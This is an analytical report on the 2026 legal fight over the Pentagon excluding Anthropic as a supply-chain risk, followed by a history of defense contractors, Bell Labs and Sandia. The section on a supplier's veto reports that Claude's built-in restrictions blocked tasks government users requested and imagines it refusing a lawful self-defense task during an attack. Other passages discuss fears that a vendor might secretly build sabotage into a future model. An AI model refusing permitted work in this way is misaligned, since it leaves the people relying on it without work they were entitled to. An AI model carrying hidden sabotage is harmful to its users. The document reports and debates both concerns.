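Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from a 2010 defense bill. Congress worried that the global market for computer parts would let enemies slip malicious code into military networks. The secretary of defense may exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops, to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. He must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. Just Security stresses that this is a narrow power over purchasing,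 not a way to sanction a company.

Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power but defines the risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to disrupt or manipulate its use. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, though it can delay both if national security urgently requires it.

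Hegseth's two threats rested on opposite claims about Anthropic. To invoke the Defense Production Act, the government would have had to say that national defense required Claude, but to designate the company, it had to say that Claude was too dangerous to keep in its systems. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, treated the contradiction as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

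The threats make better sense as bargaining, since Anthropic stood to lose something whichever one the Pentagon carried out. The Pentagon could argue that it valued the model and distrusted the company, but a company willing to corrupt its product in secret would have even more reason to do so if the government forced it to keep supplying new versions.

### The bans

Amodei published his refusal on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

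A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the supply chain designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the military, from offering Claude to any of its other customers.

The paperwork began afterward, on Monday, 2 March, when Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The notices covered all of the company's affiliates, products and services.

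On 2 March, Michael warned in his memo that Claude would be a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies began to cut ties within hours of the president's post. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model, and the Department of Homeland Security told its technical staff to block Anthropic's tools.

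### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's best argument, which applies even if Anthropic is loyal, is that commanders need to know before an operation what their equipment will do. If a supplier keeps the right to forbid some lawful uses, a commander's options depend partly on how that supplier interprets its own rules.

Suppose a warship uses Claude to sort radar and radio reports, and its guns are allowed to fire without human approval if dozens of armed speedboats attack at once. The captain considers this ordinary self-defense, but a lawyer at Anthropic might call it lethal autonomous warfare, and Claude, which Anthropic has trained to follow a set of principles, might refuse to help. Nobody on the ship would have time to settle the question during an attack, so a prudent navy would probably rather not install Claude at all than find out then whether it will help.

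Michael cited events that worried him. In a sworn declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had commented to one of the department's software vendors, questioning Claude's use in a military operation. The appeals court added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested.

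Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no control over who runs Anthropic. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who also filed a brief for the Pentagon agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor keeping control over how the military lawfully uses technology it depends on. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

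The Pentagon could not escape Anthropic's limits just by ending its own contract, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the department. The limits could still affect operations through a company two or three steps down the supply chain. If every software supplier added its own restrictions, a large military system might be subject to all of them, and no single officer would know the whole list.

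These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to depend on Anthropic. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but also thought Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability. These reasons are weaker grounds for treating the company as a potential saboteur, because a supplier that states its limits openly lets the customer plan around them or buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had worked under these two limits since it began using Claude.

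The events Michael cited also look less alarming in detail. The real-time call would have loosened the contract's limit by providing a way to get permission for something otherwise ruled out. Before the bans, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the national security version.

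The argument about a veto also doesn't justify the broadest measures. Anthropic gains no say over military operations when the Treasury uses Claude or when a contractor uses it to write advertisements for its civilian products.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under Section 4713 to go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under Section 3252 start in a district court. Each court therefore ruled on a different designation, and Lin also ruled on the public orders from the president and Hegseth.

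| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 exclusion |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic present that kind of risk? | No. The law is aimed at covert sabotage, not openly stated contract terms | Yes. The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk |
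| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No. It had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Yes. It got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

Lin relied heavily on a memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen during the negotiations, partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years by then, and nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before the end of February. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violates the First Amendment.

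She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology, since Anthropic cannot disable or alter a model already on a military network. By then the government was relying instead on its worry about what the company might secretly build into a future model, whatever the contract said. Lin pointed out that if this was the real concern, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company.

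The Pentagon also failed to follow required procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. The law also required Hegseth's letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but they did not discuss any. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic, though he never withdrew the order.

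Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a sovereign. Courts allow officials some latitude in managing their own contracts, even when a contractor's speech is involved. She held that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond that latitude because they applied to agencies with no role in national security and were meant to stop private companies from dealing with each other. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

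Anthropic lost one broad argument, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit saw the same dispute as a disagreement over a contract. The majority opinion, written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. Those restrictions had already blocked some government requests. Together with the question about the military operation, this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The majority considered that enough to create a risk covered by Section 4713.

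On free speech, the majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. But in a passage quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he refused its terms. The majority read Hegseth's insults as colorful language about the contract.

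The two rulings agree on most of the events but draw opposite conclusions about the motive. The timing can't establish the motive, because Amodei's final refusal also publicly criticized the government's position. The majority argues persuasively that his earlier advocacy did not lead the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. Lin has the better evidence about February and March, because Michael listed how the company behaved in the press as a reason to distrust it. A lab that refused the same terms without commenting publicly would be a useful comparison, but no such case is publicly known.

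The rulings are easier to reconcile on the law. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and Lin did not think an American company became one by insisting on its contract terms. Section 4713 covers "any person", which gave the D.C. Circuit more room to apply it to an American company. The measures also differed. Wanting dependable software can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator did.

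Critics think the D.C. Circuit still read Section 4713 too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and gives contractors less certainty. Nearly all AI models are trained to refuse some requests, so a rule that treats such refusals as a risk could apply to almost any lab.

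Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead reports in its case summary that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably a typo for "did not", since that view would give her no reason to dissent on the statute. It also doesn't fit her remarks at the May hearing, where, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" despite Michael's best efforts to show it.

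### Which measures are still in force?

Lin blocked the three actions before her with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and granted Anthropic a permanent injunction in August. Her March order did not cover the Section 4713 exclusion, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that exclusion in April, so it has applied continuously since March.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
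|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | The agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government no longer defends it |
| Section 3252 designation | Unlawful |
| Section 4713 exclusion from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | In force |
| Defense Production Act order | Never issued |

A defense contractor may therefore use Claude for its private customers but not in its work for the Pentagon. Keeping the two separate may be hard. A programmer who uses Claude may reuse the same code in a civilian product and a military one, and the company would have to prove which parts came from Claude. Some contractors may find it simpler to ban Claude completely. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.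 If many stop, the exclusion will have some of the effect of the wider ban that Hegseth had no power to impose.

Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic again, but they don't have to. An agency could still choose another company's model for ordinary reasons. If it was actually following the president's order, that would be hard to prove, especially if officials were more careful about what they wrote down than they had been in February.

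On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

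Anthropic's argument about notice may be one of its better ones. In August the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, in a case about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The court held that the government must warn a company and show it the unclassified evidence before labeling it a security risk, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Lin relied on that decision. The Pentagon says Anthropic's case was urgent, but it planned to keep using Claude for another six months.

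Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts reject most such requests. The full court does not seem to have answered by early December. Even if it agrees, the exclusion will probably stay in force while the judges consider the case.

In April the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. At both sides' request, that court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in.

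### What did the break cost Anthropic?

Most of the revenue Anthropic could lose came from customers that also did business with the government, and only a small part came from its own Pentagon contract. The company told Lin that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

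Some of those customers reacted before the March injunction. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

The feared collapse did not happen. The government cited April and June reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and said its valuation had also risen. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked the broadest bans, so the figures could not show how those bans would have affected the company.

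She was right about that, but the figures are still useful for judging the narrower measure. Anthropic grew during those months even though the Section 4713 exclusion stayed in force. This suggests that the company could withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer, at least for a while. A government order that frightened everyone else who sold to the Pentagon was the greater threat. In April the D.C. Circuit had described the risk under Section 4713 as "relatively contained", and so far that seems correct.

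Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled them after the designation, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The two may be describing different contracts or dates.

Anthropic also kept some valuable government relationships. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and on 17 April Amodei discussed working together on the model with White House officials. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was apparently adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest of the department removed the older ones. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work this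 closely with a supposed saboteur.

### What did it cost the Pentagon?

The Pentagon had to replace its main AI model for classified work during a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the bans, and the US military was still using Anthropic's products in the war in mid-March. Fox News reports that the military has acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that people make the final decisions.

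Public statements do not show exactly what Claude did in the war or when each unit stopped using it. Shortly after the 180-day removal period ended, about a tenth of the classified work had not moved off Claude.

The months of wartime use are some evidence against Michael's fears. The Pentagon kept running software from a company it had called hostile when sabotage would have done the most damage. It also audited Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never told Lin that it had found any. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic had no way to interfere with models it had already delivered. It is even weaker evidence about what the company might train into a future model.

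The war also helped the Pentagon in court. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed the possible harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the department gets vital AI during an active conflict. Henderson was one of the three judges who issued that order, so her later dissent does not mean she took the military's needs lightly.

The dispute may have made other suppliers warier of the Pentagon. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief there supporting Anthropic.

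## What does the history of the big military contractors show?

Anthropic kept growing after the Pentagon excluded it, partly because it earned most of its money elsewhere. Lockheed Martin could not have done the same. It is the largest of the US prime contractors, which contract directly with the Pentagon for whole systems and hire subcontractors for the parts. Nearly all its sales are to governments. This dependence has given the Pentagon a say over what such companies build, how they keep their accounts and sometimes what they pay their shareholders. It has also made the Pentagon reluctant to let any of them fail.

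### How a company comes to live on one buyer

Lockheed once built civilian aircraft, but over about 50 years it came to depend on government contracts, as Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (2026).

The most important cause is the lack of other customers. A passenger jet maker can go to another airline if one turns it down. But if the Air Force cancels a bomber, the maker has no other buyer at home and needs the government's permission to sell it abroad.

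The equipment and skills are specialized too. A production line that makes radar-evading wings can't switch to airliners without expensive changes, and much of what the engineers know is secret. Private investors are wary of paying for a factory that one customer could make worthless, so the government has often paid instead. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter in a Fort Worth factory that the government built during the Second World War and still owns. The Pentagon also makes "progress payments", which cover much of a contractor's costs while the work is under way. These arrangements reduce the capital a company needs, but it can't take a government-owned factory with it if it leaves the business.

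A bomber has one buyer and often one seller, so there is no market price, and officials work out a price from the company's costs. Since 1962, federal law has required contractors to give accurate cost data when they negotiate many large contracts without competition, and government auditors can check their books. Contractors build their accounting departments around these rules, which helps them win government work but does little to help them sell to anyone else.

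The government also limits profit. On a contract that pays a company's costs plus a fixed fee, the fee generally can't exceed 10 percent of the estimated cost, or 15 percent for research and development. If the estimated cost is $100 million, an 8 percent fee is $8 million. If the company's engineers then do the work for $80 million, officials will base the next contract on the lower figure, and the same percentage will yield only $6.4 million. The company may gain more by winning another program than by cutting the cost of the current one.

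### Public firms in private hands?

Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had worked at Boeing, argued in *Arms and the American economy* (Weidenbaum, 1968) that the Pentagon and its main suppliers were growing alike. The Pentagon was making decisions that businesses normally make. It chose the products and supplied much of the capital, and its contract rules shaped how the companies were run internally. The companies took fewer of the risks of private enterprise and came to resemble government arsenals.

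Weidenbaum also compared large contractors with civilian companies of similar size from 1962 to 1965. Although the contractors had lost some control over their business, the arrangement was quite profitable for their shareholders. The contractors earned less per dollar of sales than the civilian companies, but their return on shareholders' money was 17.5 percent, compared with 10.6 percent. This was partly because the government supplied some of the capital, so shareholders had put up less.

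In 1969 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called for the government to nationalize the big military contractors outright. He wrote in the New York Times that their claim to be private corporations made a mockery of free enterprise, according to Stanton's *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry*. Under his plan, the government would exchange its bonds for the shares of any company that depended on government business beyond a set level. Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* said there was some logic in this, since nationalization would provide steady employment and keep skilled teams together in slack years, but that few Americans liked the idea of takeovers.

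Galbraith also thought that only large corporations could afford to develop advanced technology, but Acquisition Talk's *JK Galbraith and getting the wrong answers to all the right questions* (2021) argues that later experience proved him wrong. His description of the specialized contractors has held up better than his remedy, public ownership. Public ownership would end payouts to private shareholders, but it would not by itself make a factory easier to close, because a government shipyard also has workers and a member of Congress who want it kept open.

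### The Lockheed guarantee of 1971

By 1971 Lockheed was in trouble with two aircraft. One was the C-5A, a huge military transport. Lockheed had agreed to build it under a contract that left the company exposed to rising costs. Costs rose by about $2 billion, and Lockheed accepted a $200 million loss to settle the resulting dispute with the Pentagon. The other was the L-1011 TriStar, a civilian airliner. Its engine maker, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in February 1971, and Lockheed's banks would not lend more without a government guarantee.

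Congress authorized guarantees of up to $250 million that August. The bill passed by three votes in the House and one in the Senate. Supporters warned of lost jobs, while opponents argued that a bankruptcy court could keep the military production lines running and let shareholders and banks take the loss.

As a condition of the guarantee, Lockheed could not pay dividends on its common stock while it owed the guaranteed loans. A board made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw the arrangement. The board had to demand changes in management if it found that imprudent management had left the company unable to borrow. The government therefore gained influence over Lockheed's dividends and management without buying any of its stock.

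Lockheed borrowed as much as $245 million, and the government's loan guarantee ended in 1977 without a loss to taxpayers. But the TriStar never made money, and the company stopped building airliners in the 1980s. Lockheed had tried the obvious way to depend less on the Pentagon, selling to civilians, but it needed a government rescue and ended up more dependent than before.

### The Last Supper and the mergers

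In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the big contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. They said budgets after the Cold War could support roughly one prime contractor for each type of equipment, so most of the companies represented there would not survive. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper.

The Pentagon wanted fewer contractors partly because of the way it paid them. A half-empty factory costs nearly as much in rent and management as a full one, and a contractor can charge those costs to its remaining orders. The Pentagon also let merging companies bill it for some of the cost of closing plants, provided it expected to save money overall.

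The defense contractors merged without being ordered to. Dubach lists the $10 billion merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta in 1995 and Boeing's $13.3 billion purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Raytheon bought the military businesses of Hughes Electronics and Texas Instruments. By the usual count, the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. Dubach says this took four years, but the consolidation lasted longer. TRW, for example, stayed independent until Northrop Grumman bought it in 2002.

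The government could also block mergers. When Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman, the Pentagon objected, the Justice Department sued in 1998, and the companies abandoned the deal.

By then the Pentagon had lost many of its alternatives. According to its 2022 report on competition, the number of companies making tactical missiles had fallen from 13 to three since the 1990s, and the number making fixed-wing aircraft from eight to three. Dubach cites an estimate that about 17,000 smaller suppliers also left between 2011 and 2015. The Pentagon had shown that it could reshape an industry by telling executives what it planned to buy, but afterward it was harder for it to threaten to take its business elsewhere.

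### Buybacks and pay in 2026

In 2024 Lockheed Martin spent almost $6.8 billion on dividends and share buybacks, more than its $5.3 billion profit, according to Warren, Blumenthal and colleagues, a group of Democratic lawmakers. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which tends to raise the price of the rest. President Trump similarly accused contractors of rewarding investors while delivering weapons late, and on 7 January 2026 he signed the executive order *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (White House, 2026).

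In its opening section, the order declares that contractors may not pay dividends or buy back stock until they produce better equipment on time and on budget. The sections that carry this out are narrower:

- **Within 30 days, and continuously afterward:** Hegseth identifies contractors that are slow, underperforming or investing too little, and that have made payouts during that period.
- **For 15 days after notice:** The contractor can negotiate and, where the law permits, submit a recovery plan approved by its board. If that fails, Hegseth may use contract remedies or the Defense Production Act.
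- **Within 60 days:** The Pentagon takes steps to put new terms into future contracts. The terms ban payouts during underperformance, tie executives' bonuses to delivery and production, and allow Hegseth to freeze base salaries, apart from inflation, if he finds that the company has fallen short.

Congress had already limited how much executive pay a contractor can charge to its contracts. The new terms also cover what the company pays its executives out of its own money. Because these are contract terms, a company can refuse them by giving up the contract, but a company that depends on Pentagon revenue has little choice but to accept.

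Military contractors' shares fell when President Trump criticized the companies, then recovered when he proposed a $1.5 trillion defense budget for 2027, up from $901 billion (Newsday, 2026). Investors seem to have cared more about the prospect of more orders than about possible restrictions.

In August, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Lee sent Hegseth a comparison of the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, in a letter posted by the Office of Senator Lee (2026). These are the figures in its appendix for six of the contractors, in millions of dollars:

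| Company | Buybacks and dividends, 2025 | Buybacks and dividends, 2026 | Capital spending, 2025 | Capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 1,500 | 816 | 454 | 511 |
| Northrop Grumman | 782 | 401 | 256 | 167 |
| General Dynamics | 983 | 622 | 142 | 203 |
| RTX | 890 | 915 | 513 | 546 |
| Boeing | 0 | 0 | 674 | 1,200 |
| GE Aerospace | 2,200 | 2,600 | 208 | 331 |

RTX's payouts rose slightly, although the senators wrote that the first four companies in the table had all cut theirs "dramatically". The senators also credited the top five with increasing capital spending by over $650 million. Most of that increase was Boeing's, and Boeing had no payouts to divert because it had paid shareholders nothing in either quarter. The first four companies together reduced payouts by about $1.4 billion but raised capital spending by only about $62 million. The order may have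 kept money from shareholders, but by spring there was little sign that the companies were investing the money in factories.

The companies that depend more on government sales were generally the ones that cut their payouts. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics, which sell mostly to the government, cut theirs by between a third and a half. RTX and GE Aerospace, which also have large businesses in airliner engines, paid out more. But Huntington Ingalls, which builds warships and sells almost entirely to the government, paid out about the same as before. One quarter is too short to prove much, because companies often change the timing of buybacks.

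The change may not last, either. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, wrote in September that buybacks had largely paused, but that the industry had done this voluntarily, hoping to avoid a law. Dividends continued. In February, Warren quoted Northrop Grumman's chief executive as answering "100%" when asked if the company would keep paying them, according to a hearing transcript from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In October, Lockheed Martin announced its 24th consecutive annual dividend increase and a record $292 billion of unfilled orders, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lockheed Martin Q3 2026* (2026).

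A law would be harder for contractors to wait out. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a provision in the 2027 defense authorization bill that would halt contracts for companies making such payouts, unless the defense secretary had approved their investment plans. Contractors have lobbied against the provision. Schisgall (2026) reports in *Defense Contractors Slip on Geopolitical Developments, Possible U.S. Ban on Buybacks* that Lockheed Martin's shares were down 5 percent and Northrop Grumman's 6.2 percent on 18 June, although an agreement to end the fighting with Iran also contributed to the drop.

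### When the Pentagon needs the contractor

In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth traced the sequence of major contracts at large aerospace production lines. When a line finished one contract, it usually received another within about a year, often for a similar product. Kurth called this the "follow-on imperative".

One of the clearest cases is the government-owned factory in Fort Worth, then run by General Dynamics. The company delivered its last B-58 bomber in October 1962 and won the contract for the F-111 in November. Military evaluators had preferred Boeing's design, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he chose General Dynamics because the Air Force and Navy versions of its design had more parts in common.

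The timing alone doesn't prove that the Pentagon bought aircraft to keep factories open. A company whose production line is about to fall idle has experienced workers and spare capacity, so it may make the best offer. Kurth also studied only a small number of lines. And the government let some companies fail in the aircraft business. Eugene Gholz showed in a 2000 study, which challenged theories like Kurth's, that Curtiss-Wright, one of the largest contractors of the Second World War, left aircraft manufacturing because it could not win enough work afterward. The Pentagon could do without Curtiss-Wright more easily because it had many other aircraft makers at the time.

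Large contractors also seem to suffer less when they are accused of fraud. In *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Valaria Vendrzyk (1999) measured how companies' share prices moved when the press reported fraud investigations or indictments, after allowing for the market as a whole. Companies on the Pentagon's list of its top 100 contractors lost very little value, while the rest lost a significant amount. The smaller contractors also tended to lose government business afterward.

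Company size could explain part of the difference in share prices, since the same fine is a smaller fraction of a bigger company's value. The lost business is better evidence about the Pentagon's behavior. Officials can suspend a company that cheats, but suspending the only maker of a submarine would also leave the Navy without new submarines.

### What makes dependence measurable?

The government's share of sales is the best single measure of how much a company depends on the state. Dubach gives 92.5 percent for Lockheed Martin, 55 percent for RTX and 35.8 percent for Boeing, but these figures may not be directly comparable. In its annual report for 2024, Lockheed Martin attributes 73 percent of its sales to the US government and most of the rest to international customers, so Dubach's figure seems to include sales to foreign governments. Boeing's figure is its defense division's share of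 company sales.

Several other features help show how hard it would be for either side to leave:

| Feature | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Specialized equipment and staff | How much of the business could serve other customers without costly changes |
| Government capital | The share of plant the government owns, and how much of the cost it pays before delivery |
| Control over prices and profit | The share of sales priced from audited costs |
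| Freedom to sell elsewhere | The share of products that need a license for export |
| Alternative suppliers | How many other companies could do the work, and how long a switch would take |

The last of these shows how much the Pentagon depends on the company, which can be a lot even when the company depends only modestly on the Pentagon. Boeing earns most of its revenue outside its defense division, but the Air Force would still struggle to replace it because only three companies make the Air Force's fixed-wing aircraft.

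## What do Bell Labs and the federally funded research centers show?

AT&T did a great deal of weapons work for decades without coming to depend on it, because most Americans with a telephone were its customers. That civilian income was also the main source of funding for Bell Labs, its research arm. The Pentagon therefore had little leverage over AT&T as a buyer, though the government could still put pressure on the company through antitrust law. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is in nearly the opposite position, since it works almost entirely for a government sponsor and accepts limits on whom else it may serve.

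### A telephone monopoly that made missiles

In 1956 AT&T's operating companies owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, which based its products on Bell Labs' research. Regulators limited AT&T's rate of return, but its income was steady enough to pay for basic science. Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950 and had already invented the transistor.

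In 1945, the Army asked Bell Labs to work out how a guided missile could shoot down bombers. This led to the Nike Ajax, which guarded American cities from the mid-1950s. Western Electric was the prime contractor, and Douglas Aircraft built the missile. Bell Labs and Western Electric then spent years on the harder problem of stopping ballistic missiles. Their work ended with Safeguard, which the Army brought into full operation in North Dakota in 1975 and began closing within months.

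### Running Sandia without a profit

Sandia began in 1945 as the part of Los Alamos that assembled atomic bombs outside Albuquerque, New Mexico. The University of California managed Los Alamos but never liked being responsible for Sandia. Its regents thought a university should not make ordnance in peacetime. When the university asked to give Sandia up, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons, wanted a manager that knew how to run factories as well as laboratories.

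On 13 May 1949, President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, offering the company a chance to perform "an exceptional service in the national interest". Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. Yet the government now wanted to hire AT&T because it combined research with manufacturing.

Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, recounts that Wilson asked for assurance that the government would not use the Sandia contract against AT&T in court. Justice Department officials told the commission that they saw no antitrust reason to hold back. Wilson noted privately that David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, had hinted that the department did not plan to press the suit. Wilson formally accepted on 1 July.

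He insisted on taking no profit or fee. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for profiting from munitions, and AT&T did not want the same reputation. General James McCormack, who handled the matter for the commission, would have preferred to pay a fee because he thought it would let the commission criticize the work and hold AT&T responsible for its blunders. Without a fee, the government had less to withhold if it was unhappy with the work.

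AT&T also got unusually lenient terms. It had to follow "good industrial practice" instead of a detailed list of permitted costs, and the government agreed to cover claims from accidents even if AT&T's staff had been negligent. But AT&T could gain little from the laboratory commercially. The subsidiary that ran it started with $1,000 in capital, and the government owned the buildings and decided what happened to new patents. Until 1983, AT&T could sell Sandia only communications equipment.

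Few of the staff came from AT&T, although many of those who did held senior posts. People from AT&T made up 14 of the 1,742 employees on the day of the takeover and 13 of the 8,200 in 1987.

AT&T could therefore leave without breaking up the laboratory. It handed Sandia to another contractor on 1 October 1993, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*. A Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017 (Sandia Lab News, *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab*, 2019). Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* says that at 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, including Sandia, the government owns the site and equipment and a contractor supplies the managers and staff.

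### How the Defense Department helped keep AT&T whole

In its 1949 suit, the Justice Department accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's operating companies bought only from Western Electric, and AT&T refused to license some of its patents. The department wanted to split Western Electric into three competing companies and make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding.

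The case was still unresolved when President Eisenhower took office in 1953, and his antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, wanted to clear a backlog of 144 cases. In private meetings that year, Justice Department officials suggested they might drop the demand for a breakup if AT&T offered a concession they could present as a result, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*. AT&T persuaded the Defense Department that dividing Western Electric would make it less able to meet urgent military needs, and defense officials then lobbied Barnes to dismiss the case.

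The two sides settled on 24 January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but gave up a good deal:

- It had to license its existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable royalty.
- It could not enter any business except regulated communications. This kept it out of computers, which its managers did not think very important at the time, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.
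- Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) and the government.

The exception for government work let the military keep its supplier. AT&T had avoided a breakup partly because the Pentagon needed it, but the settlement limited its other ways to earn money and left the government as Western Electric's only important customer outside the Bell System.

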